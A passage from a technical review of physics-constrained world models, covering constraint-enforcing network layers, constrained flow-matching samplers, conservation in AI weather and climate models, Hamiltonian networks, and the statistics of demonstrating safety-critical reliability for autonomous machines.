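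$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial v}{\partial y}=0.$$

A two-dimensional flow with velocity components $u$ and $v$ is called divergence-free if it obeys the law $\partial u/\partial x+\partial v/\partial y=0$. To obey this law exactly, the network predicts one smooth function $\psi$ instead of predicting $u$ and $v$ separately, and the program sets $u=\partial\psi/\partial y$ and $v=-\partial\psi/\partial x$. The two terms in the law are then the same second derivative with opposite signs, so they always cancel. For example, if $\psi=x^2y$, then $u=x^2$ and $v=-2xy$, and the terms are $2x$ and $-2x$. Jack Richter-Powell, Yaron Lipman and Ricky Chen extended this approach in 2022 to fluids whose density changes over time.

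### Layers that enforce limits

Simple limits are also easy to build in. To keep a drill's predicted torque below its maximum, a developer can pass the network's raw output through a sigmoid, a function whose value always lies between 0 and 1, and multiply the result by the maximum.

Min and Azizan's HardNet enforces several limits at once, as long as they have the linear form $b^l\le Ay\le b^u$. The limits can change with the input. For each row of $A$, HardNet calculates how far the raw output $\hat y$ lies beyond its limit. Call the list of these excesses $r$, with a minus sign for values that are too low and a zero for values within their limits. The corrected output is

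$$y=\hat y-A^{\mathsf T}(AA^{\mathsf T})^{-1}r.$$

Suppose two carts run on the same track and their centres must stay at least 0.5 metres apart. If the network predicts positions of 1.0 and 1.4 metres, the gap is 0.1 metres too small. HardNet moves each cart by 0.05 metres, to 0.95 and 1.45.

The formula requires the rows of $A$ to be independent, so $A$ can't have more rows than the network has outputs. *CAffNet* (2026) removes this restriction by projecting onto selected subsets of the constraints. Min and Azizan also prove that, under mild conditions, a network with their layer can still approximate any continuous function that obeys the constraints.

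Grontas and colleagues' Πnet covers a wider class of constraints, those that define a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two allowed points contains only allowed points. The friction limit $|F_t|\le\mu F_n$ qualifies when $\mu$ is known. Πnet alternates between a projection onto the equalities and a step that pulls each value back within its limits, and the results of the two steps gradually converge. The equalities hold, but the inequalities may be slightly violated because Πnet stops after a set number of rounds. In a toy problem, all 1,000 test cases met every constraint to within 0.001.

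Both groups tested their layers on the same type of problem, in which a network chooses 100 numbers to minimise an objective function while meeting 50 equalities and 50 inequalities. The table compares the layers with conventional solvers, which took 1.2 seconds in Min and Azizan's test and 42 seconds for the 1,024 cases in Grontas and colleagues' test. The groups used different computers, so their times are not directly comparable.

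| Method | Tested by | Violation left | Cost compared with the solver's | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Min and Azizan | Up to 0.4, with all 50 equalities broken | 8% worse | 0.4 milliseconds |
| HardNet | Min and Azizan | 0.0 | 1.3% worse | 7 milliseconds |
| Πnet | Grontas and colleagues | 0.00000 on average | 0.35% worse | 13 milliseconds |

The layers thus gave better answers and smaller violations than the penalty. They were also far faster than the solvers on this problem, but that advantage depends on how hard the problem is. When Grontas and colleagues simplified the cost function, a conventional solver took 2 milliseconds for a single case and Πnet took 5.5.

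A planner would have to run such a layer many times. The planner that Tian and colleagues studied needs 150 batches of 300 predictions for each plan. At 13 milliseconds or less per batch, Πnet would add at most two seconds. With 1,000 outputs and 1,000 constraints, it would add at most 42 seconds, which is too long for a machine already moving. A single prediction of that size takes only 6 milliseconds, so the layer could still check the machine's final plan.

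These are tests of optimisation, not of world models, but the layers can be attached to any network whose outputs include the constrained quantities. One of Grontas and colleagues' other tests comes closer to a rollout. Their network planned the positions, velocities and accelerations of several vehicles, and the layer made every step obey an equation of motion,

$$p_{t+1}=p_t+hv_t+\tfrac12h^2a_t,$$

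where $h$ is the time step. It also enforced limits on speed and acceleration. The longest plans had 750 steps and about 9,000 variables.

### Models that generate samples

Many world models sample possible outcomes instead of giving a single best prediction. In flow matching, a relative of diffusion, the model starts from random noise and moves it in small steps along a learned direction until it resembles the training data. *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching* (2026) describes three ways to impose a law on such a model. Guidance steers the sampler towards the constraint but doesn't guarantee that the samples satisfy it. A penalty in training improves the samples overall but doesn't ensure that each one obeys the law. Constrained sampling makes every sample obey the law but often lowers sample quality.

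Adding a physical constraint during training has the practical advantage of not slowing the sampler. Baldan, Guardone and Liu (2025), in *Physics vs Distributions*, adjust each training step so that improving the physics doesn't undo progress on matching the data. Their method balances the two aims better, but the constraint is still soft.

Liang, Sun and Samaddar (2025) point out in *Chance-constrained Flow Matching for High-Fidelity Constraint-aware Generation* that physical laws apply to finished samples. A half-finished temperature map is still partly noise, so it need not conserve heat. The obvious way to constrain the sampler, projecting after every step, forces it to do so and can disrupt the rest of the process.

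Utkarsh, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Constrained Flow Matching*, avoid this by correcting an estimate of the finished sample:

1. From the current noisy state, the program runs the model quickly to the end to estimate the finished sample.
2. It projects this estimate using the linear formula, with the slope of the constraint in place of $A$.
3. It moves back along a straight line from the corrected sample towards the original noise, stopping slightly further along than before.
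4. It repeats these steps until the sample is finished, and then projects again if any violation remains above the tolerance.

The method handles nonlinear equalities but not inequalities. Utkarsh and colleagues tested it on simulations of heat, fluid flow, chemical reactions and shock waves, and reported a constraint error of zero in every case. The method also reduced the squared error of the average solution from 0.046 to 0.002 for heat, and from 0.137 to 0.0005 for shock waves with a given starting state. However, the constraints included the starting state or the conditions at the edges, which the unconstrained model was not given, so at least some of the improvement must have come from this extra information rather than from the conservation laws.

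Park, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *MintFlow*, largely removed this advantage from their comparison. They took the starting state and other conditions from the unconstrained model's own samples, so the constraints gave the sampler little new information. They then solved the physical equation numerically from each sample's starting state and measured how far the sample differed from the solution.

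| Sampler | Heat: violation | Heat: error | Reaction and diffusion: violation | Reaction and diffusion: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.005 | 0.056 | 1.9 | 0.036 |
| Physics-constrained flow matching | 0.0000001 | 0.445 | 0.000008 | 0.228 |
| MintFlow | 0.000004 | 0.012 | 0.0003 | 0.026 |

In this test, physics-constrained flow matching almost eliminated the violations but made the error six to eight times as large. The constraints covered the starting state, the edges and the conserved total, so a sample could satisfy them all and still evolve wrongly in between. Park and colleagues' sampler, MintFlow, changes an intermediate state just enough for the unchanged model to produce an acceptable sample. It left larger violations than physics-constrained flow matching but had the lowest error on both problems. Park and colleagues also designed the comparison, so an independent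 test would be valuable.

Running time also varies a lot between samplers. In physics-constrained flow matching, the computation for each projection grows in proportion to the size of the sample, provided there are few constraints, but the sampler projects at each of 100 or 200 steps. Park and colleagues timed MintFlow at about 0.2 seconds on 64-by-64-pixel images, where the constraint was to match a damaged original. D-Flow, an older method that repeatedly adjusts the starting noise, took more than 150 seconds.

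### An engine for the motion and a network for the picture

Developers can also leave the physics to a physics engine and use a neural network only for appearance. Suppose a company wants to test how its driving software reacts to a skidding lorry. The engine computes the position and angle of every vehicle at each time step. A simple graphics program turns these into outlines and a depth map, which records the distance from the camera to each point. The network then fills in realistic paint, rain and road surface.

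The engine's guarantees cover the positions it computes but not the picture the network generates. The network might draw the lorry half a metre too far left or leave out its trailer, and driving software that relies on cameras would react to the lorry as drawn. The company can check for this by running an object detector on the generated images and comparing the results with the engine's positions. A planner that reads the positions directly avoids this problem.

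In another kind of hybrid, the network corrects the motion that a physics engine predicts. The engine might predict a stopping distance of 40 metres, and a network trained on real braking might add three metres for worn tyres. Such a correction can capture effects that nobody has written equations for, but it can also break the physical laws that the engine's prediction obeyed. It is safer for the network to correct a force or a friction coefficient and let the engine recompute the motion, because the engine still prevents solid bodies from overlapping, to its usual accuracy.

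Companies have begun to market world models as having built-in physics. Fysics AI, a Shanghai start-up founded by a former Nvidia manager, launched one called Fysiverse in June 2026 (Feng, 2026, *How a Chinese physical AI start-up's new paradigm bypasses US road maps*). The company says that the model has physical laws embedded in its code and addresses the "physical illusions" of existing models, but this is a sales claim rather than a measured result. A survey by Wang and colleagues describes current generative world models as sampling likely outcomes rather than solving for physical motion, and still lists formal physics and combinations of different kinds of model as directions for future research.

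### Contact, hidden masses and pixels

Even an exact formula is exact only up to rounding, because networks commonly store numbers to about seven significant digits or fewer. Iterative methods also leave an error because they stop at a chosen tolerance. These errors are usually harmless in a single prediction but can build up in a rollout. If the total momentum can rise by 0.001 at each step, it can rise by 1 over 1,000 steps. For an isolated system, the program can prevent this buildup by comparing the total at each step with the original total instead of the previous one.

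Contact is harder, because its constraints are not convex. A block can rest on a table, with the table pushing it up with a force of 10 newtons. It can also be held two centimetres above the table, with no force from the table. Halfway between these states, the block would be one centimetre above the table and the table would still push it up with 5 newtons. A method that needs a convex set cannot allow both real states without also allowing this impossible one. Grontas and colleagues left collisions between vehicles out of their planning test because Πnet is limited to convex constraints.

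*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) handles some nonconvex constraints by dividing the allowed region into convex pieces with flat sides. A second network estimates which piece is nearest, and the program projects the output onto that piece. If the estimate is wrong, the output may move further than necessary, but it still lands in an allowed piece. Chung and Kousik used this method to build controllers for simple simulated systems in which the controller sets an object's acceleration. The controllers stayed safe from every starting state in the verified region and lost a third as much performance as those produced by an earlier method for repairing unsafe networks.

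The number of pieces can grow quickly, however. Two boxes that slide on a floor without turning can avoid each other in four ways, because one can be to the left of the other, to its right, in front or behind. Ten boxes form 45 pairs, which gives up to $4^{45}$ combinations, or about $10^{27}$. Many of these are impossible, but listing the rest would still be difficult for a crowded shelf.

Other laws depend on quantities the machine cannot observe. The momentum projection, for example, needs both masses. Suppose the second body looks like a 3 kg box but weighs 2 kg, and the network correctly predicts velocities of −1.33 and 2.67 metres per second. With the wrong mass, the predicted momentum appears to be 6.67 instead of 4, so the projection replaces the correct velocities with incorrect ones, −1.60 and 1.87.

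Letting the network predict the mass as well doesn't necessarily help. With the originally predicted velocities of −1.5 and 1.9, a mass of about 2.89 kg makes the momentum exactly 4. The law then constrains almost nothing, because the network can predict whatever mass fits its velocities. It becomes useful again only if the same mass has to fit several collisions, or if someone weighs the box.

Video models don't even output the velocities. The latent states inside learned models don't usually help, as *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao and colleagues, 2025) explains, because each physical quantity is spread across many of the numbers. A proof about these numbers therefore doesn't establish anything definite about the physical world. A developer could train another network to read positions and velocities from the video and then constrain those readings.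 But the guarantee would cover only the readings, and the sampler might satisfy the constraint by changing the pixels in a way that makes the second network misread the motion, without correcting the motion itself.

Peper and colleagues propose reserving parts of the latent state for named physical quantities from the start. During training, the developer would match those parts to measured positions or speeds where available, and otherwise to rougher information, such as a range of possible positions. A projection could then act on the named quantities directly. This is more practical for a warehouse robot, whose owner can weigh the boxes and track them with sensors, than for a model trained on unlabelled internet video.

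## Whether obeying physical laws makes a prediction safe to act on

A model can obey the laws of motion on every input and still predict the wrong thing, because the laws usually allow more than one outcome. Take again the 1 kg body that moves at 4 m/s and hits a 3 kg body at rest. The result depends on their bounciness $e$, which is the speed at which they separate divided by the speed at which they came together. Lumps of clay stick together, so $e$ is 0, while hard steel balls come close to 1. Conservation of momentum then gives the final velocities

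$$v_1=1-3e,\qquad v_2=1+e.$$

The kinetic energy is 8 joules before the collision and $2+6e^2$ joules afterwards, so it does not rise for any $e$ from 0 to 1, and all these outcomes obey physical laws. But the first body continues forwards if $e$ is below a third and bounces back if $e$ is above a third. At $e=1$ it would reach a person standing one metre behind the point of impact in half a second, whereas a model that assumes $e=0$ predicts that it will never reach them.

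The laws limit the first body's final velocity to between −2 and 1 m/s, and the second's to between 1 and 2 m/s. A planner that allows for the whole range can keep the person safe without knowing $e$, just as the cautious car allowed for every value of friction. But if the model returns only one of the outcomes the laws permit, and the planner treats it as the only one possible, the plan may be dangerous.

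### Scenes that look alike

Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Viable World Models*, tested this problem on scenes that look nearly the same but behave differently. The researchers, at the University of Texas at Austin, built the scenes in two physics engines. They kept the layout and camera fixed and changed properties that a picture may not reveal:

- A ball rolls down a ramp into a tower of blocks. The blocks may be wood or steel, and the ball or some of the blocks may be bouncy.
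- The ball hits one or two walls of jelly, or a cup of liquid, instead of the tower.
- A robot arm pushes a freestanding wall at different heights and on floors with different friction.
- A robot pours liquids of different viscosity from one glass into another.

They tested three kinds of model, each on some of the scenes. The first, GPT-5.5, is a language model that also accepts images. It received still pictures of four ramp scenes, with varying amounts of description, and answered each prompt five times. With little description, it sometimes predicted that the ball would miss the target or never start rolling. Most of these mistakes disappeared when the prompt specified the release and the collision, but the model still often got the outcome wrong. In one scene, the ball struck a single jelly wall below the wall's centre of mass and toppled it forwards, but GPT-5.5 often predicted that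 the wall would only deform or slide.

GPT-5.5 was better at predicting the direction of a change. It usually recognised that a lower release would soften the impact and that honey would slosh less than water. But it often said only that the cup might tip or spill, when the simulated cup did both. Thorpe and colleagues count this as a weakness, which seems harsh because the prompts left out some of the properties that determine whether a cup tips. A planner would also be safer with a "might" than with a confident guess.

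The second model was LTX-2, a video generator that ranked first among open models in April 2026. The researchers gave it the opening frame of the cup and jelly wall scenes, with a written description of what should happen in each. In the cup video, neither the ball nor the cup moved correctly after contact, and the water behaved erratically. In the jelly video, the contact between the objects was wrong. These errors clearly violate physics, so they add to the evidence from the video benchmarks but don't show that a model that obeys physical laws can fail.

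The third test does show this. V-JEPA 2-AC, the joint-embedding model for robot arms, planned how to push the wall, and a physics engine simulated the plan, so the resulting motion obeyed the engine's laws. Even so, the plan for a high push reproduced only the rough shape of the intended movement. When the researchers changed the wall's material to concrete, the plan did not reliably adapt. The planner searched for actions that would make the scene resemble a picture of the goal, without an explicit estimate of the wall's density or friction.

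The appendices describe these results in words and pictures but give no success rates, so they don't show how often such failures happen. The main argument doesn't depend on those rates. If two scenes produce the same picture but different outcomes, a model that receives only the picture and returns one answer must be wrong about at least one of them. Making the model larger or making it obey physical laws more closely can't fix this. The model needs more information, which might come from touching the object, weighing it or watching it move.

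### The simplest model that answers the question

Thorpe and colleagues argue that the right world model is the simplest one that keeps every distinction that could change the answer to the question at hand, rather than the one that includes as much physics as possible.

Pushing a wall is a good example. Suppose a robot pushes a uniform wall of thickness $w$ at height $h$, on a floor with friction coefficient $\mu$. The wall slides when the force exceeds $\mu$ times its weight, and it tips when the force exceeds $w/2h$ times its weight. As the robot pushes harder, the wall therefore tips before it slides if

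$$h>\frac{w}{2\mu}.$$

If the wall is 10 cm thick and $\mu$ is 0.5, it tips when the robot pushes more than 10 cm above the floor. If $\mu$ is 0.25, the robot has to push above 20 cm to tip it. A push at 15 cm therefore tips the wall when $\mu$ is 0.5 but slides it when $\mu$ is 0.25. A model can predict which will happen from only the wall's thickness, $\mu$ and the height of the push, without the wall's weight, colour or texture. It would also need the weight to predict, for example, whether the robot's motor is strong enough.

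Thorpe and colleagues' own examples are more elaborate. In one, a robot has to pour half of an unknown liquid from a glass into a jar. It first makes a test pour, and a program then simulates that pour with different viscosities. The program looks for the viscosity whose simulation best matches how fast the jar filled, when the liquid first arrived, how much stayed in the glass and how much spilled. The robot can use this viscosity to choose how long to tilt the glass, since a liquid like honey needs a longer tilt than water.

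In another example, the researchers tested whether a truck could cross a flooded road. They started with a three-dimensional reconstruction of the road from aerial images, which looked realistic but contained no physics. They added solid ground, simulated water and a truck, and the truck failed the safety test. But this result holds only for the conditions they assumed. They acknowledge that aerial images cannot establish the water's depth, the current's speed or the road's grip, so a system should report how much its answer depends on each.

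The proposal's weak point is choosing which properties to include in the model. In these demonstrations, the researchers knew which property mattered because they had designed the scene around it. They call selecting the right model automatically the central open problem. If a robot's software treats the floor's friction as irrelevant, the robot will knock the wall over even though its simple model obeys every law it contains.

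### What conservation adds to weather and climate models

Weather and climate models provide some of the best evidence on what physical constraints add. They output pressure, humidity and temperature directly, so a program can total the air and water in a prediction and correct any imbalance. Researchers have also trained the same network with and without such corrections.

*Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (Sha, Schreck and colleagues, 2025) adds corrections to FuXi, a leading AI weather model, that conserve the total mass of dry air and balance the global budgets of water and energy. These corrections reduced the imbalance in dry air by 80–95% and the imbalance in energy from about $10^{16}$ watts to about $10^9$ watts.

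The forecasts also improved, most of all for rain. FuXi's rain forecasts had been worse than those of the European weather centre's conventional model, but with the corrections they were slightly worse for the first three days and about 5–7% better after that. Forecasts of temperature, pressure and wind also improved from about the fourth day, and the improvement tended to grow on later days. The main stage of training took only about 20% longer.

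Enforcing conservation of water improved FuXi's rain forecasts partly by changing what the network learned. The original FuXi predicted drizzle in places that are usually dry, such as the South Pole. In the corrected version, too much drizzle upsets the global water budget, and the program restores the balance by scaling down rain everywhere, including where it really fell. That increases the training error, so the network learns not to predict the drizzle. Sha and colleagues say that developers have to retrain a model to use their scheme.

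The corrected and uncorrected models blurred fine detail equally, because correcting the global energy total doesn't put the energy in the right places. The uncorrected model remained usable, and its imbalances after 15 days were no larger than those in its training data. Sha and colleagues say forecasts that break conservation laws are "not necessarily inaccurate", although persistent violations can make a simulated climate drift.

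Over longer periods, the benefit is less clear. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes a climate model that predicts the atmosphere six hours at a time, for decades or longer, and conserves dry air and moisture. In versions trained without these constraints, the pressure due to dry air changed by up to 20 pascals, about 0.02%, and the water budget was sometimes out by more than 0.2 mm of rain a day, compared with average global rainfall of about 3 mm. Conserving dry air reliably reduced the error in average surface pressure. Conserving moisture made average rainfall more accurate in some versions but not all. Neither constraint made much difference to errors in the geographical pattern of pressure or rain.

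Conservation doesn't seem to be the reason these models stayed stable either. An earlier version without the constraints, described in *ACE* (2023), violated both budgets but had no systematic drift in its dry air over several years. Watt-Meyer and colleagues later wrote, however, that its surface pressure drifted unrealistically. They also report that about a third of the simulations from NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with written equations for air flow, became unstable within 30 years. So a model with a lot of physics built in can be less stable than one with little.

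### Lawful, stable and wrong

The newest version of the climate model, from November 2026, keeps the mass and moisture constraints. McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) report in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* that it ran for 1,000 simulated years with almost no drift in the amount of water in the air. Given historical sea temperatures and carbon dioxide levels, it also closely reproduced the warming since 1940.

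The researchers then held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level but let the sea warm as observed. The model predicted only about half the warming observed between 1980 and 2019. McGibbon and colleagues call this drop "too large to be physical", because a warmer sea should warm the land even if carbon dioxide stays the same. Carbon dioxide and temperature rose together in the training data, and the model had learned to use carbon dioxide as a shortcut for predicting temperature.

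This matters for any machine that plans, because planning requires repeatedly predicting what would happen if something changed. Chen and Zhu describe a prediction that breaks an invariant law as a breakdown of causal reasoning, but here the causal reasoning failed while the constrained budgets still balanced. The model does not enforce conservation of energy. Enforcing it might reduce the error, but a balanced global energy total would not determine how much of the warming should happen on land.

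McGibbon and colleagues also tested a change unrelated to conservation, removing the part of the training objective that compares predictions with the data at each spatial scale. The typical error in average temperature across the globe rose from 0.20 to 0.94°C. The choice of training objective can therefore affect accuracy at least as much as a conservation law.

### Which part of the physics helps

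The same question applies on a smaller scale to Hamiltonian networks, which are designed to conserve a learned energy. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019) reported in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* that these networks trained faster and generalised better than ordinary ones. Many researchers attributed these gains to the conservation of energy.

In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested the parts of the Hamiltonian design separately and found that most of its advantage came from second-order structure rather than energy conservation. With this simpler feature, the program updates position from velocity, as it must by definition, so the network has to learn only the acceleration. Adding it to an ordinary network closed most of the gap with the Hamiltonian one. When the two kinds of network made equally accurate predictions,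 they also conserved the real energy about equally well. The remaining gap appeared mainly in systems described by angles, where the formula for the energy is simpler to learn than the formula for the motion.

Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026), in *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, gave new support to the Hamiltonian design. They trained both kinds of network on the same data from a frictionless pendulum, with almost the same number of parameters and the same method for stepping predictions forward in time. The table gives errors averaged over five training runs, in millionths of the pendulum's own units.

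| Length of prediction | Squared error in motion: ordinary | Squared error in motion: Hamiltonian | Largest energy error: ordinary | Largest energy error: Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of a swing | 0.31 | 0.14 | 275 | 151 |
| 3 swings | 14 | 8.9 | 1,880 | 216 |
| 16 swings | 3,490 | 221 | 9,080 | 216 |

After 16 swings, the Hamiltonian network's energy error was 42 times smaller than the ordinary network's, and its squared error in the motion was 16 times smaller. The Hamiltonian network also did better on two bodies in orbit. Neither network had second-order structure built in, so such structure cannot explain the difference. But Kemunto and colleagues did not test an ordinary network with second-order structure, which Gruver and colleagues recommend as the alternative.

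The table also shows that a model can nearly conserve energy and still become less accurate over time. The Hamiltonian network's energy error had stopped growing by the third swing, but its squared error in the motion was about 1,500 times as large after 16 swings as after one-third of a swing, because the simulated pendulum gradually fell out of step with the real one.

### Constraints that do harm

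A constraint can also make predictions worse if it doesn't fit the system. For instance, conservation of energy doesn't fit a model that tracks motion but not the heat from friction.

Suppose a warehouse robot shoves a crate out of its way at 2 m/s and follows it. A model that conserves the crate's kinetic energy predicts the crate will keep sliding and leave the path clear. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the crate stops after about half a metre, and the robot runs into it.

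Gruver and colleagues found this kind of harm in tests. Hamiltonian networks without a friction term fitted damped pendulums poorly. On simulated walking and hopping robots, which use motors and hit the ground, they did worse than ordinary networks on every system tested. Second-order structure helped in both cases, because velocity is the rate of change of position with or without friction.

Correcting a network's output can cause similar errors. If $e$ is 0.5, the two colliding bodies end up at −0.5 and 1.5 m/s, with a total kinetic energy of 3.5 joules. Suppose a network predicts these velocities correctly, and a program then adjusts them to keep the energy at 8 joules. The velocities become −2 and 2 m/s, so the prediction for the first body is now wrong by 1.5 m/s.

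Choosing constraints is even harder in medicine. Chen and Zhu point out that rigid-body physics has little bearing on internal medicine, and suggest constraints such as the ranges of blood pressure and oxygen that a body can survive. These could stop a model from predicting nonsense, but a model that keeps every prediction within the survivable range cannot warn a doctor when a patient's blood pressure may be about to leave it. The range would work better as a threshold for raising an alarm than as a limit on what the model may predict.

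Training data can themselves break a physical law. The water budget doesn't balance in ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather used to train many of these models, because its makers adjust the simulated air to match observations without adjusting rain and evaporation to fit. The version of ACE2 trained on ERA5 still balances the budget exactly, with only small errors in average rainfall. Enforcing the balance makes sense here because it fits the real atmosphere better than the data do.

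### Where physical law leaves the outcome open

In some of the most dangerous situations, physical law rules out very little. Suppose a pedestrian is standing on the kerb, one metre from the path of a car travelling at 10 metres per second. If the friction coefficient of their shoes is 0.5, they can accelerate at no more than about 4.9 m/s², so they need at least 0.64 seconds to step into the car's path. The car covers about six metres in that time, so physical law rules out their stepping in front of it only when it is closer than that.

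But the car needs about seven metres to brake to a stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, even if it reacts instantly, so it has to decide whether to slow down while both outcomes are still physically possible. A better physics model would not help much with this decision. The car needs evidence about people, such as whether this person is looking at the traffic or running for a bus, or it needs to drive slowly enough to stop in time whatever the person does.

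Ma and colleagues therefore want models to separate physical consequences from social ones, such as how other drivers respond, and operational ones, such as two cars each waiting for the other to move. In one of their examples, a car makes a slightly pushy merge on a motorway. It hits nothing, but the driver behind brakes, and the braking spreads back through the traffic. This whole sequence obeys the laws of physics, but so would a prediction that left out the braking.

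### A violation as an alarm

Physical laws are still useful as a test. If a law applies and the program has measured the relevant quantities correctly, a clear violation proves that the prediction is wrong, even if nobody knows the true outcome. For example, the earlier prediction of −1.5 and 1.9 m/s has too much momentum, so a program can reject it without knowing how bouncy the bodies are.

However, the alarm can miss large errors and catch small ones. Suppose the bodies are perfectly bouncy, so the true velocities are −2 and 2 m/s. The rejected prediction was wrong by 0.5 and 0.1 m/s. A prediction of −0.5 and 1.5 m/s passes the momentum and energy checks but is wrong by 1.5 and 0.5 m/s. The alarm can also be false if the program has the wrong mass for one of the bodies, although it would still be useful to learn that something in the system is wrong.

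How well the alarm works depends on whether violations and errors tend to occur together. Gruver and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two on simulated pendulums and springs, for both kinds of network. That supports using violations as a warning, at least in systems without friction. But in Kemunto and colleagues' test, an alarm based on energy would have been nearly useless for the Hamiltonian network, because its energy error stayed level while its predictions of the motion went wrong.

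Enforcing a law can therefore remove a warning sign. Once a program has corrected every output, they all pass the check, even those that were badly wrong before. Developers can preserve the warning by recording the size of each correction. If a warehouse robot's model suddenly needs much larger corrections than usual, the robot can slow down or hand over to its backup controller, and engineers can later check whether the model, the assumed weight of a box or a sensor was at fault.

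## Whether statistical evidence can reach safety-critical levels

A world model can obey every physical law and still be wrong, so developers also have to measure how often a machine that uses it fails. The rarer the failures must be, the more testing this takes.

Let $p$ be the probability of a dangerous failure in each trial, and suppose the trials are independent. A machine gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, testers need so many failure-free trials that a machine with rate $p$ would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

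$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}.$$

The same rule works for failures per hour.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one machine | Time with 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
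| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The last row is the aviation target for a single catastrophic failure condition. Every row assumes no failures during the test. One failure raises the requirement from $3/p$ to about $4.7/p$, and two raise it to $6.3/p$. A company with a large fleet can meet the requirements in the first two rows, and perhaps the third, as long as its machines encounter a realistic variety of conditions.

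### Why software engineers found no shortcut

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) examines several ways to shorten the testing, including extrapolating from debugging. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions after 23 fixes. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

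Another option was to run the tests faster than real time, which works for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. This doesn't help with a flight controller, which handles ten or more inputs a second. World models have an additional problem because their predictions have to match reality. A developer can replay recorded drives quickly but can't speed up the driving that produces new recordings.

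Multiplying failure rates, as aircraft engineers do for independent hydraulic systems, is a valid shortcut for software only if the programs also fail independently. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would then fail together only once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, Butler and Finelli point out, a 100-year test would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

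Multiplying a planner's failure rate by its safety filter's gives a very small number, but testing cannot confirm it. The multiplication also assumes that the two fail independently. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that separately built programs fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. Fog, for example, is hard for any program that relies on cameras.

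Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a failure-free test says about the future. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of running another $t$ hours without failure, after $t_0$ hours without one, is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A machine that has completed 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of completing another 1,000, and a 10% chance of completing another 9,000. It would need a billion hours of testing without failure to have an even chance of completing another billion.

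Strong prior evidence would help, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that developers had any strong enough. If a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of success, which is encouraging but far below the certainty needed. Combining such a record with a long failure-free test improves confidence only modestly. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest safety level, but also says that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

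### Starting from a justified belief

A later answer, conservative Bayesian inference, lets an assessor use prior evidence without claiming to know more than it shows. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to driverless cars. The assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the car's failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal $\varepsilon$. The method then considers every prior belief consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car. To reach 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$ with no failures, the car has to drive about

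$$n\approx\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(19\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

miles, where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%.

In 2013, American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Showing that a self-driving car matches that rate takes 275 million fatality-free miles under the classical statistical rule. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs 69 million fatality-free miles, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

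The saving in test miles comes from the assessor's prior confidence. At $\theta=0.95$ the logarithm in the formula is zero, so the car needs no test miles, because the assessor began with the required confidence. Someone still has to justify that confidence, for example by verifying a simple emergency-braking system that works separately from the learned software. This method also gives no support for a rate below $\varepsilon$, however long the test.

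When failures occur, Zhao and colleagues' method can require many more miles of driving than the classical one. They calculate that if 43 fatalities have occurred, showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles with the classical method and 79 billion with theirs. Easier targets are more practical to demonstrate. If a farm vehicle is allowed one failure per 1,000 miles, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles can be enough when the assessor has strong prior evidence.

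Software updates are another problem. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an old version's record can count towards a new one. Suppose the old version has completed the 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the old version did, because the strong prior belief concerned only the old version. A developer that retrains its world model every few weeks could keep losing much of the evidence it has gathered.

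The quality of the records matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can stop a driverless car's planned action. In one example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log records only "four failures", a reader can't tell whether all four were missed dangers. They show that even cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

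Evaluating the monitor is also difficult because, when it brakes and no accident follows, nobody can see what would have happened without the braking. Engineers have to simulate that alternative, so the evidence that the monitor works can depend on a world model even when the monitor itself doesn't.

### The limit of simulated testing

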